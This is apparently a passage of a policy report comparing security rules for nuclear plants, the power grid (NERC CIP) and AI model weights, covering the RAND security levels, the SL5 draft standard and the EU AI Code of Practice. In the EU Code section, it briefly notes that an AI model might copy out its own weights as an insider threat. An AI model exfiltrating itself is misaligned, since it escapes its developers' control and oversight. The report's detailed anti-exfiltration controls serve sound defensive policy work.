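The timing is the most worrying part. An inspector can check a ten-guard minimum by counting. If the plant chooses the number, the main evidence that it chose well is a realistic mock assault, and the NRC is handing those exercises over to the plants during the same years. A performance-based rule with a weak test may require less security than the prescriptive rule it replaced.

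The proposal changes the cyber rule less, because the NRC already considers section 73.54 performance-based. It would let applicants for new reactors choose a newer version, which sets the level of protection by the harm an attack could do. The main change for existing plants is in Regulatory Guide 5.71. The NRC would remove about 19 percent of its controls, a modest cut after 16 years, and let plants take credit for good practices outside the catalogue.

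According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the president's order set an 18-month deadline for final rules, which fell in November 2026. On 28 October, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a rule on licensing evidence was the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC had completed under the order. The security rule was therefore still a proposal then, and plants remained under the 2009 wording.

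## The electric grid: detailed rules by impact level, and how slowly they change

Nuclear plants choose their own cyber controls, at least on paper, but the rules for the rest of the North American power grid spell out many of the controls. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes these rules as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. About 1,670 US companies and agencies were subject to them in June 2025, according to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).

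### One table, three impact levels

A company first sorts its computer systems by how much disabling or misusing them would harm the grid. The high-impact level consists of the control centres that run large parts of the grid. The medium level is mostly smaller control centres, big power stations and major substations. The low level covers the remaining systems that support the grid.

The detailed standards then list duties in tables, with a column naming the systems each duty applies to. NERC adapted this idea from NIST's risk framework. *CIP-007-6*, NERC's standard on everyday system security, has about twenty rows, and five of them show how the grading works.

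| Duty | High-impact systems | Medium-impact systems |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with new security patches on a fixed cycle | All | All |
| Change known default passwords | All | All |
| Close network ports that the system does not need | All | Only those that outside networks can reach |
| Keep event logs for 90 days | All | Only those at control centres |
| Review a summary or sample of the logs every 15 days | All | None |

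An engineer can find the right row and know what to do, and an auditor can use the same row to check that it was done. This is an advantage over the chemical programme, where the requirements for each tier differed mostly in their adjectives.

But the levels measure only the harm an attack could do. The table doesn't describe the attacker, so a reader cannot tell whether the high-impact duties would stop a criminal gang or only a careless amateur. Someone would have to work that out before using a table like this for RAND's security levels, which are based on the attacker's capabilities.

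Grading each system on its own also misses attacks on many systems at once. CIP-007 does not apply to low-impact systems, which have a lighter standard. In March 2026 FERC (2026) approved stricter duties for them to reduce the risk of compromise. According to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, these duties are password protocols for remote users and intrusion detection, and the reason for them is coordinated attacks on low-impact systems. Attacking many small substations at once can cause a blackout, but stealing many weak models does not give the thief a strong one, so this problem is smaller for model weights.

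### Thirty-five days, twice

The patching rule is the best-known number in the CIP standards. It has four steps:

1. The company lists the sources, such as software vendors, from which it learns about security patches for its systems.
2. At least once every 35 days, it checks what those sources have released and decides which patches apply to its equipment.
3. Within 35 days of that check, it installs each relevant patch, writes a dated "mitigation plan", or revises an existing plan. The plan sets out what the company will do about the weakness and by when.
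4. It carries out the plan on time, unless its own senior manager for CIP, or a delegate, approves a revision or an extension.

If a utility checks for patches on 1 March and a vendor releases one the next day, the utility can wait until 5 April to look at it and until 10 May to act, 69 days after the release. Even then, it can write a plan instead of installing the patch.

The rule sets no maximum length for a plan, and the deadline doesn't have to be a date. NERC's guidance allows "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration". The 35 days therefore limit how long a company can take to decide, but not how long the weakness stays open.

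There is good reason not to require companies to install every patch. A patch can crash the equipment it was meant to protect, and a grid operator may refuse any change to its systems during a heat wave or a storm. CIP-007's drafters wrote that they did not intend such a requirement. They wanted companies to know about their weaknesses in good time and manage them. In practice, CIP-007 is a prescriptive timetable that contains a small plan-based rule.

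However, the timetable is the same for high- and medium-impact systems, and the same for a trivial flaw as for one that criminals already use, while TSA lets pipeline companies rank patches by risk. An article on the trade site Energy Central questions whether utilities need to check every 35 days for every version of every installed product, and argues for a risk-based rewrite. The cycle also doesn't cover publicly known flaws that have no patch yet. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), an article from one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, advises utilities to track all their vulnerabilities anyway.

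The penalties also encourage delay. NERC grades violations by severity. A company that checks for patches more than 65 days after its last check gets the second-highest grade, while one that misses a deadline in its own mitigation plan gets the highest. A cautious compliance manager will therefore write plans with distant deadlines.

### Three days for the worst flaws

In June 2026 the US government's own advice moved far from 35 days. CISA (2026) issued a binding directive to federal agencies and warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it.

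The directive ranks flaws by four factors: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports a three-day deadline for the most dangerous combinations and a check for signs that someone has already broken in. Agencies can leave the least risky flaws until later, sometimes until a system's next major upgrade.

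In September, the FBI's Colleen Ferranti went further, saying that organisations could no longer patch quarterly and should patch continuously, according to risk (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). Jason Bilnoski, an FBI deputy assistant director, said that the basic measures that would have stopped past attacks, such as multi-factor authentication, would also stop those of the next 18 months. If he is right, some prescriptive duties stay useful and only the timetables become outdated.

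None of this binds utilities, although CISA "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to adopt the directive's actions, according to AFCEA, a professional association for defence technology. A utility can patch in three days and still comply with CIP-007, but auditors will hold it to CIP-007, the older text. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management*, a notice from the Texas enforcement body about its priorities for 2026, repeats the 35-day cycle.

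The directive also sets many deadlines. It differs from CIP-007 mainly in that its deadlines depend on the danger and CISA can change them quickly. It replaced one directive from 2019 and one from 2021, while FERC approved the current CIP-007 in January 2016. CISA has an easier job because it gives orders to government agencies and does not need an industry's agreement.

A three-day deadline would be risky for a control room that cannot restart its computers in a storm. It would suit an AI developer better, because taking one of its servers offline for an hour does not endanger anyone.

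### Twelve years to make room for virtual machines

A virtual machine is a software copy of a computer. One physical server can run many of them, and they share its processor, memory and storage. Ordinary companies rely on them because they save hardware and let staff keep systems separate and replace a broken one quickly.

The CIP standards suited virtual machines poorly, though they did not forbid them. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) describes the old approach as physical and device-based, centred on traditional security perimeters. A company had to draw a boundary around a set of devices and record what was installed on each. But staff can move a virtual machine from one server to another, so it may have no fixed device. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, told FERC that virtual machines improve security through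 isolation. The rules therefore probably made it harder for some utilities to adopt a safer design.

The revision took about twelve years. The early dates come from the drafting record in NERC's *CIP-007-7* (2023) and the later ones mostly from FERC.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | NERC's Standards Committee lets the project request go out for comment |
| July 2016 | The committee accepts the request |
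| January to March 2021 | First formal comment period and ballot |
| September 2023 | Fifth draft of the new CIP-007 |
| July 2024 | NERC asks FERC to approve 11 revised standards |
| September 2025 | FERC proposes to approve them |
| 19 March 2026 | FERC approves them in Order No. 919 |
| 26 May 2026 | The order takes effect |
| 2028 | Utilities must comply |

FERC accounts for about 20 months of this. Drafting and voting inside the industry took more than eight years, nearly five of them before the first ballot. The project also covered other revisions in its early years, so virtual machines did not cause all of that delay. Utilities then get two years to prepare, but can switch early on any of three dates between late 2026 and late 2027.

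The change took so long because a large and varied industry had to agree on wording. NERC had to revise 18 definitions and add four, because so many duties depended on terms written for physical devices. The change itself is not expensive, since FERC expects about 400 companies to have extra paperwork, at a one-off cost of roughly $49,000 each, and no company has to adopt virtual machines.

The new standards, which FERC calls "objective-based," name fewer specific controls. They state a security objective and let the company choose how to meet it, and utilities may keep their old perimeters. NERC argues that objectives will adapt to newer technology without another rewrite. The grid is moving in the direction TSA took in 2022, but more slowly, since TSA made the change in one year.

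A weight-security rule that went through a process like NERC's would be too slow to keep up with AI development. In 2016, when the virtual machine project began, nobody had trained a model like the ones developers now want to protect. TSA's emergency power is the opposite extreme. A regulator of AI developers would need something in between, such as a short statute with technical details that an agency can amend.

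### Exceptions that companies grant themselves

Order No. 919 also settled a dispute about the grid's equivalence clause. Some equipment cannot meet some rules, and a group of Midwestern utilities gave the examples of satellite clocks and door-lock control panels. Since 2008, a company has been able to apply for a "technical feasibility exception" by justifying it, proposing another safeguard and planning how to eventually do without the exception.

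Utilities disliked the procedure because they had to seek approval again whenever they added a device to an existing exception, even another copy of the same door panel with the same safeguards. NERC proposed to drop the application requirement. Under its new wording, duties would apply "per system capability", and a company that could show its equipment could not meet a requirement would choose an equally effective safeguard itself.

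FERC agreed that approvals could delay useful security work, but it objected that neither NERC nor FERC would know how many exceptions companies were taking, or why, until an audit. It also noted that the obligation to use another safeguard appeared only in NERC's explanations, not in the standards. FERC let the new wording stand and ordered NERC to add clear criteria for using an exception, mandatory reports from each company that uses one, and a yearly summary for FERC with the companies' names removed.

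FERC's version looks better than either alternative because a company can install its substitute at once and the regulator still learns about it. TSA made pipeline operators wait for permission and received more than 380 requests. Under NERC's first proposal, regulators would not have known about the substitutes. But under FERC's version, a bad substitute stays in place until somebody reads the report and objects. NERC has not yet shown how it will review the reports, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2029.

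### Physical security: from flexible to specific

One CIP standard, CIP-014, has moved the other way. It covers physical attacks on the most important substations, the sites where transformers and switches connect power lines. It began as a plan-based rule, under which each owner assessed which of its substations were critical, studied the threats to them and wrote a security plan. According to a later FERC document, FERC wanted someone other than the owner to verify the assessment when it ordered the standard in 2014.

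In November 2022 attackers hit six substations in Oregon and Washington. On 3 December someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, damaging transformers and circuit breakers. Five undamaged substations also lost service, and about 42,000 customers lost power in cold weather. Twelve days later FERC asked NERC whether CIP-014 covered the right sites, whether its risk assessment needed firmer criteria, and whether every substation should have a minimum level of protection.

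Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), by the consultant Patrick Miller, describes NERC's answers of April 2023. NERC thought the coverage was broad enough. It rejected a fixed minimum, arguing that one would not hold up against a sophisticated or coordinated attack. But it found that utilities' risk assessments were inconsistent and sometimes lacked the technical rigour that other planning standards require. NERC attributed the inconsistency to the rule's wording, which was not specific enough.

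The other requirements depend on the risk assessment. An owner whose study finds that the grid can survive the loss of a substation does not have to write a security plan for it. A lenient method therefore removes the duty, much as a narrow definition of "critical" systems would for a pipeline operator. Outside verification evidently did not solve this, probably because a verifier without a common method has little to compare an assessment with.

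NERC then wrote the method into the standard. FERC approved the new version, CIP-014-4, on 10 September 2026, and FERC's *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) praises its "consistent approach" to identifying critical sites, along with tighter timelines and better verification. The main changes concern the study that owners have to do:

- The number of requirements rises from six to ten.
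- Owners must document their methodology.
- They must run dynamic simulations, which calculate how the grid behaves in the seconds after a sudden failure, when one fault can set off others.
- A new rule on sites within 1,500 feet brings a neighbouring substation into the model.

A draft from the previous year, NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), shows how detailed the instructions had become. It required owners to assume that an attack also knocks out the substation's communications and the automatic equipment that isolates a fault, so that the fault lasts longer. Owners had to justify any more favourable assumption technically.

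NERC added detail on how owners decide which sites need protection, but it still lets them choose the protection and does not list required fences, cameras or walls. A rule on model weights could similarly set how developers assess their risk, for instance by requiring them to assume that an intruder already controls one employee's laptop, and leave them free to choose the defences. Without a set method, two companies with similar models could report very different levels of risk simply because one made more optimistic assumptions.

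Making a rule more specific did not speed up the process. The drafting team formed in November 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of 2024, but it needed four drafts and finished in June 2026. FERC approved the rule within two months of receiving it, since nobody protested. Owners have until 1 October 2028 to comply, nearly six years after the shooting in Moore County.

Supply chain rules may change in the same way. FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) found gaps in how the CIP rules address risks from suppliers' products, and gave NERC 18 months, until March 2027, to submit new or modified standards.

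### Working to the audit

A common complaint about detailed rules is that companies aim to pass the audit and lose sight of security. Alrich (2017), a blogger on the CIP standards, gives an example. An auditor had told a utility that its mitigation plan must do more than explain why it could not install a patch and name a future date for doing so. The utility asked Alrich whether this was right. He consulted another auditor, who agreed that the plan must also state how the company will deal with the weakness.

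The utility was asking how little it could write. One email proves little about an industry, and in this case the auditors insisted on the substance, but the system encourages that question. FERC notes that auditors rely on a company's documentation to judge compliance, and CIP-007 lists acceptable kinds of evidence, such as screenshots, installation records and signed procedures.

Some of that evidence is only loosely related to security. High-impact systems must have protection against the use of unnecessary physical ports, such as a spare USB socket, and a warning sign counts as protection. NERC admits in its guidance that the sign will not stop an intruder and is meant to remind employees not to charge their phones there. That is useful, but a company that puts signs on every socket gets the same audit result as one that locks them all.

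Plan-based rules have the same problem, which realistic tests like the NRC's mock assaults can reduce.

### Why a grid needs common rules

The best argument for the CIP approach is that power companies are connected, so a failure at one can spread to others, as the five undamaged substations in Moore County illustrate on a small scale. A company that spends less on security keeps the savings, while its neighbours bear part of the risk. Those neighbours cannot inspect its control room, so they depend on a rule that sets the same minimum for everyone and on auditors who apply it consistently. FERC insisted on clear criteria for exceptions partly because the regional bodies might otherwise judge the same case differently.

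AI developers are not connected like this, so stealing one company's weights does not give a thief access to another's. But if two companies have models of similar ability, a thief needs only one of them and will choose the easier target. Strong protection at one developer then does little for the public while the other stays weak. This supports requiring the same minimum resistance to theft for models of similar danger, though companies could use different controls to reach it.

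## Control lists written for weight security: RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 draft

RAND's security levels only name an attacker to stop, so RAND also wrote a list of controls for each one. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a much more detailed draft for the top level alone. In both cases, turning the goal of stopping an attacker into a list of things to build and do involved a lot of judgement.

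### From 38 attacks to five lists

RAND began by collecting 38 ways someone could steal weights, from attacking out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It kept an attack on the list if there was evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that remain secret.

The experts then scored how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each attack against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent in a single attempt, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent.

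| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Controls begin at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Extorting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Placing a spy among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Using leverage over the company itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

Controls against an attack start at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that attack. A programme against disloyal employees, including background checks, therefore starts at SL3, and investor vetting starts at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and above 1 only for state operations, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave out the controls against them.

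The cut-off is fairly generous to attackers because the scores describe a single attempt. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 89 percent of the time. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the total risk.

RAND revised the lists with the experts rather than applying the rule mechanically, and added controls that aren't aimed at any particular attack. The most important requires multiple independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. The number of layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because stronger attackers are more likely to know about unreported software flaws.

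### Copies of the weights, level by level

The controls on copying and access show how the lists grow. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Where the weights may be | Who can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly with standard cloud providers, encrypted on a best-effort basis | Relevant groups of employees; a log records which account opened them and when |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops; the company prevents copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them | Relevant employees, including the whole development team, who log in with a physical security key |
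| SL3 | A few centrally managed places; a new full copy needs approval from several people, including a key executive | Nobody reads the file directly; between 20 and 100 people have special access, depending on its type |
| SL4 | Separate machines with a few controlled connections; hardware limits how much data can leave | No outside companies; changes to the access software wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues can object |
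| SL5 | A network with no outside connection, or sealed devices that can run the model but cannot release the weights | Nobody works with the system alone |

SL3 is the turning point. Up to SL2, a trusted researcher can open the file, and so can anyone who takes over that researcher's account. From SL3, researchers work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND offers three ways to build one:

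- The security team approves a few programs, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. It has to review them carefully, because a program that reads one weight at a time can run until it has read them all.
- Researchers run any code they like on a machine that lets very little data out.
- Researchers work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connections, and nobody carries storage devices in or out.

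RAND lets the security team reject any of these designs or add others, so the SL3 entry is partly performance-based, with the designs as examples. The entry is also burdensome, because many popular tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights and do not fit any of the three designs.

The limit on outgoing data works because the weight file is large. In RAND's example, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to leave a server that lets out 400 kilobytes an hour. A thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed or partial copy can still work well. RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file, which would still take about 28 years.

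RAND's other figures are looser. It suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the file's size a year, but also a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researchers. Together, those researchers could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model. Based on RAND's advice about useful size, 50 colluding or hacked accounts could take out a useful amount in two months. At SL4, the limit covers every connection and is a percentage, for example 5 percent of the weights a year. Unlike a quota in gigabytes, a percentage stays equally strict as models grow or shrink.

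### How firm the lists are

RAND offers the benchmarks only as guidance and warned that they would probably need corrections. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but they disagreed much more deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 list would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

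Two of the disputes concern the controls on copying. Some experts said weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Experts also argued heatedly over limits on outgoing data. Supporters thought the limits would barely affect legitimate work, while opponents thought they would severely harm it and still not stop a thief.

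A legislator who copied the SL4 or SL5 list into law would therefore be choosing a side in an unsettled argument. The SL1 and SL2 lists are a safer basis for a fixed rule because the experts agreed on them and most of their controls are ordinary good practice.

Even the agreed parts can go out of date. SL1 allows a text message as the second proof of identity, which fails when a criminal takes over an employee's phone number. SL3 gives the company seven days to install critical updates on its main systems, while CISA now gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

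### A draft standard for the top level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is version 0.1 of a standard for SL5. Its authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that started in March 2025 and works with engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data centre operators. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, but this does not imply that those people endorse the text.

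The SL5 draft is meant to defend against RAND's OC5 attacker, a state operation with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It is written mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. The draft predicts that such a model will be worth more inside the company than as a product, which makes a strict design easier to accept. The network has no connection to the outside world, so a company could not use it to sell access to a model over the internet.

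Besides weights, the draft protects research that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into models, and the answers they give. The company decides which models need this protection. That is reasonable in a voluntary standard, but a law would need an outside test, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by not naming any model.

### An overlay on an existing catalogue

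The SL5 draft is an overlay, meaning a set of additions and changes to an existing catalogue of controls. It builds on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a general catalogue known as SP 800-53, which many high-security organisations already use. The draft reprints each NIST control, fills in some of its blanks and adds guidance for SL5.

Control SC-7(10) shows the method. NIST requires a result, which is that the organisation prevents exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of data out of a system). It also requires tests, at an interval the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add a design requirement, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, but they leave the testing interval blank and do not set a figure for the limit.

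The SL5 draft contains 43 controls, plus building requirements that have no equivalent in NIST's catalogue. A company that met all of them would still not be at SL5, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions are meant to add most of the controls from existing high-security frameworks.

### An enclosed network with a narrow exit

The main technical controls fit inside one another:

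1. The company builds a network with no outside connections, known as an air gap. It can include several buildings, and all its equipment and workstations sit in secure rooms built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material.
2. Inside that network, the company keeps the weights in "weight enclaves". Only systems that need the weights, such as those that train or run the model, go there. They run only code that the company has tested and signed, and nobody can write and run code there interactively.
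3. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit should make it infeasible to copy out the weights within an acceptable time, even if every alarm fails.
4. Where the wider network links two buildings, the traffic passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. An attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to break the other.

The experts in RAND's study had disagreed about limits on outgoing data, but Thiergart and colleagues made such a limit the last line of defence. It works only if the weights are much bigger than everything that has to leave the enclave. A company that used thousands of copies of its model as researchers might struggle to meet this condition, because the copies' experiments run outside the enclaves and their code and reports have to be sent out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its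 answers, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. Either would probably make the AI researchers less useful, and the paper gives no estimate of how much.

If a small model became dangerous, the limit could stop working altogether. RAND raised the same concern about its own version and said that a company in this position would need other controls.

### Five tiers of staff

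The SL5 draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two tiers also go through verified interviews. When two people jointly approve an operation on the weights, at least one must be a custodian.

The tiers seem less useful once the building rules apply. Only someone in the top tier may enter a secure room without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Every workstation on the network is in a secure room, so the rules, read literally, would require an ordinary researcher to have either the custodians' clearance or a custodian nearby all day. A company would probably clear far more people at the top level than the tiers suggest.

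The SL5 draft's intervals for repeat checks also look arbitrary, running from 18 months in the lowest tier to 13 months in the highest. RAND's SL3 list, meant for a much weaker attacker, calls for screening every six months for people with access to the weights. The SL5 draft adds continuous monitoring, which may justify the longer gap, but it does not explain the figure.

They acknowledge a bigger weakness, that a private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers to vet staff well enough to counter this attacker.

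### Results, designs and borrowed standards

The requirements differ in how much they leave open, and some of them combine several approaches.

| How the draft expresses the requirement | Examples | What could make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| It states a result | The exit limit makes weight theft infeasible; a hacked computer cannot read the memory of the AI chip attached to it | Very little, but someone has to judge whether the company achieves it |
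| It fixes a design | No outside connections; each enclave in one building; two encryption devices from different suppliers; double doors at every entrance | A better or cheaper design |
| It cites another document | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for encryption devices; SP 800-161 Revision 1 for suppliers; TEMPEST/1-92 for stray radio signals | A new edition, or a mistake in the citation |

The requirements in the SL5 draft that state a result should last longest. The requirement that a chip keep its data from the computer around it does not depend on any one product, and the draft gives technical approaches only as examples. But a required result can be impossible to achieve. The draft requires systems that screen incoming data for hidden attacks to resist attempts to fool them. It acknowledges that no existing method can do this against a sophisticated attacker, so a company could not comply if the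 requirement were law.

The simplest designs are also likely to last. Disconnecting a network or using two suppliers protects against flaws nobody has found yet, so neither measure depends on knowledge of current attacks. The rule that each enclave must stay in one building looks less likely to last, because it depends on how companies train models and how far they can trust long-distance encryption.

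The draft's citations will probably go out of date before the rest of it. Ten of the 43 controls begin with an instruction to apply SP 800-161 Revision 1, NIST's guide to supplier risk, so a new edition would affect nearly a quarter of the draft. The document on stray signals dates from 1992. The references link to unofficial archive sites for copies of it and of a US National Security Agency specification for shielded rooms, but a company that had to obey these documents would need official copies.

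Citations can also be wrong from the start. For its sealed SL5 devices, RAND asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption hardware, but that standard has only four levels. An engineer will notice this error in guidance, but in a statute it would create a requirement that nobody could meet until the legislature corrected it.

### Why fix designs this early

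Thiergart and colleagues know that parts of their draft are uncertain, but they still want companies to act on it now. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A company can't put up a shielded building or get a new kind of chip in six months, so that work has to start earlier.

Chips are the clearest case for listing specific controls. A manufacturer has to include security features before it sends the design to the factory, so a buyer who asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later generation. According to the draft, even Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for some protections, and Nvidia's threat model for them leaves out physical attacks. A chip designer can work from a list that names protected memory, encrypted links between chips and tamper detection, but could not tell from an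 outcome such as "resist a state attacker" which features to add.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, says that on the current path AI will probably start automating AI research before anyone achieves SL5. The SL5 draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, which leaves a tight schedule even if all goes well.

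Nevo, RAND's lead author, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not invest enough on their own, because the public bears much of the harm from a theft and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Nevo wants the US government to help develop the security tools so that they are ready if needed, and says that having them ready does not slow AI down. The plan starts with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars would follow.

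Lead time is a good reason to specify buildings and chips early, because otherwise there may be nothing to install when the need arises. It is a weak reason to specify things that a company can change quickly, as several of the draft's controls do, including those on the intervals for repeat checks, the yearly review of access agreements and the human review of suspicious data. The draft could have left these for a later version.

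It also supports early purchasing and pilot decisions more than early law. A buyer can write chip features into a purchase contract and change them in the next one, and a government can fix a design for one pilot site. A statute would bind every company to the first attempt. The SL5 draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how much shielding the racks need. If a law settled these questions now, a company might have to rebuild if later evidence favored a different design.

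### Training in more than one building

One open question, how to handle training across several data centres, could decide whether companies accept the standard. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and the draft does not allow this over a network. Each enclave must stay in one building, no network may connect two enclaves directly, and someone must physically carry any transfer above the exit limit on encrypted storage devices.

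A connection fast enough for ordinary training would probably also be fast enough to copy the weights out, so the exit limit alone rules out such a connection. Raising the limit between enclaves would mean relying on encryption, and the authors are not sure that even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance line from a state attacker.

The SL5 draft accepts that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under these rules. Its one suggestion, which it calls speculative, is a form of training in which the sites synchronise once a day by exchanging storage devices. The restriction would have little effect on a company that can fit its whole training run into one building, but a company that cannot would have to build a larger site or train a smaller model. For some companies, this makes it by far the most expensive requirement in the draft, and it rests on a doubt about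 encryption that research might remove. The draft asks for evidence, which it says may change the requirement.

The SL5 draft also raises open questions about enforcement. One is whether having the company's own security chief certify that its secure rooms meet the standard gives any real assurance compared with government approval. Others are whether companies can legally monitor staff as closely as the draft expects in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, and how to vet employees who are not US citizens.

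Tests would give better evidence of security than a certificate. RAND's SL4 list includes software that continually tries to send data out of the protected system and a team that looks for ways to smuggle out the weights. Nevo proposes quarterly test attacks by US intelligence and military cyber units, similar to the nuclear regulator's mock assaults. The SL5 draft requires tests for exfiltration but doesn't specify who should run them, how often, or what counts as passing.

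### NIST's own overlays

NIST is writing its own overlays on the same catalogue. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned uses, four for organisations that use AI and one for those that develop it. NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems in October 2026, after the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

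NIST's overlay project lists model weights among the components it will cover, but it has produced little on protecting them. NIST originally planned to publish a draft overlay in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published an outline instead and postponed the first drafts to the quarter ending in June (NIST, 2026). On 20 October the project page still had only the outline.

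That outline covers predictive AI, and its two examples are forecasting machine breakdowns and screening job applicants. It includes the same control against exfiltration as the SL5 draft, but NIST plans to add only explanatory discussion to that control, with no limit on outgoing data. The outline also assumes that a system needs the catalogue's moderate set of protections, an assumption NIST has said it will revisit. The SL5 draft builds on much stricter government frameworks, and RAND expects a company to meet the US government's high standard for cloud services by SL4.

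The volume for AI developers is the one that could deal with weight theft. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says this volume would link the catalogue to an earlier NIST guide that identifies the parts of a model most important to security. The page marks this work "resources pending", and NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. The overlays will be optional, and the plans do not name any attacker the overlays should stop.

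NIST derives its overlays partly from its 2025 list of attacks on AI systems. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of a new edition of that list, which concentrates on attacks against AI agents and has a different document number. The first overlay may therefore cite an outdated list when it is published.

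## What current law and proposals ask of AI developers

RAND's benchmarks, the SL5 draft and NIST's overlays are voluntary. The laws that now apply to AI developers contain far less detail on weight security. The European Union goes furthest, in a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. California requires the largest developers to publish their own approach and follow it. US federal policy focuses on letting the government see new models before release, so much of the protection depends on policies that companies write and can change.

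### The EU Code: each company names its attackers

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. A provider may also show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

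Companies that sign the Code commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure. The next measure makes "adequate" more specific by requiring each company to define a Security Goal, which "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. The Code also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model might copy out its own weights.

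Among the official texts, the Code comes closest to RAND's method of defining protection by the attacker it must stop. But RAND describes the attackers itself, while the Code leaves that to each company. A company could take "non-state external threats" to mean a lone amateur or a criminal gang with $1 million, and it has to consider a foreign intelligence service only if it expects an attack from one. Two companies with similar models could therefore set very different goals.

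An appendix lists 25 objectives and gives a measure for each. These six bear most directly on weight theft.

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold them |
| Stop unauthorised access in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a dedicated security chip |
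| Stop unauthorised access while the model runs | Confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Stop unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation for each person and program, checked at least every six months |
| Make it harder to copy the weights out | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output |
| Keep out insiders who seek a job in order to steal | Background checks on anyone who might reasonably get access |

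Much of this resembles RAND's list for SL3. RAND gives figures for the number of people with special access and for outgoing data, while the Code only calls for companies to limit both.

A company may depart from any listed measure without permission if it uses "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". It must justify the substitute in a report that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must receive by the time the model goes on the market. In the same report, the company must describe the Security Goal, explain how its measures meet it, and state how far they align with guidance such as RAND's. This arrangement avoids the approval queue that TSA created in 2021, and FERC chose a similar one for the grid in 2026.

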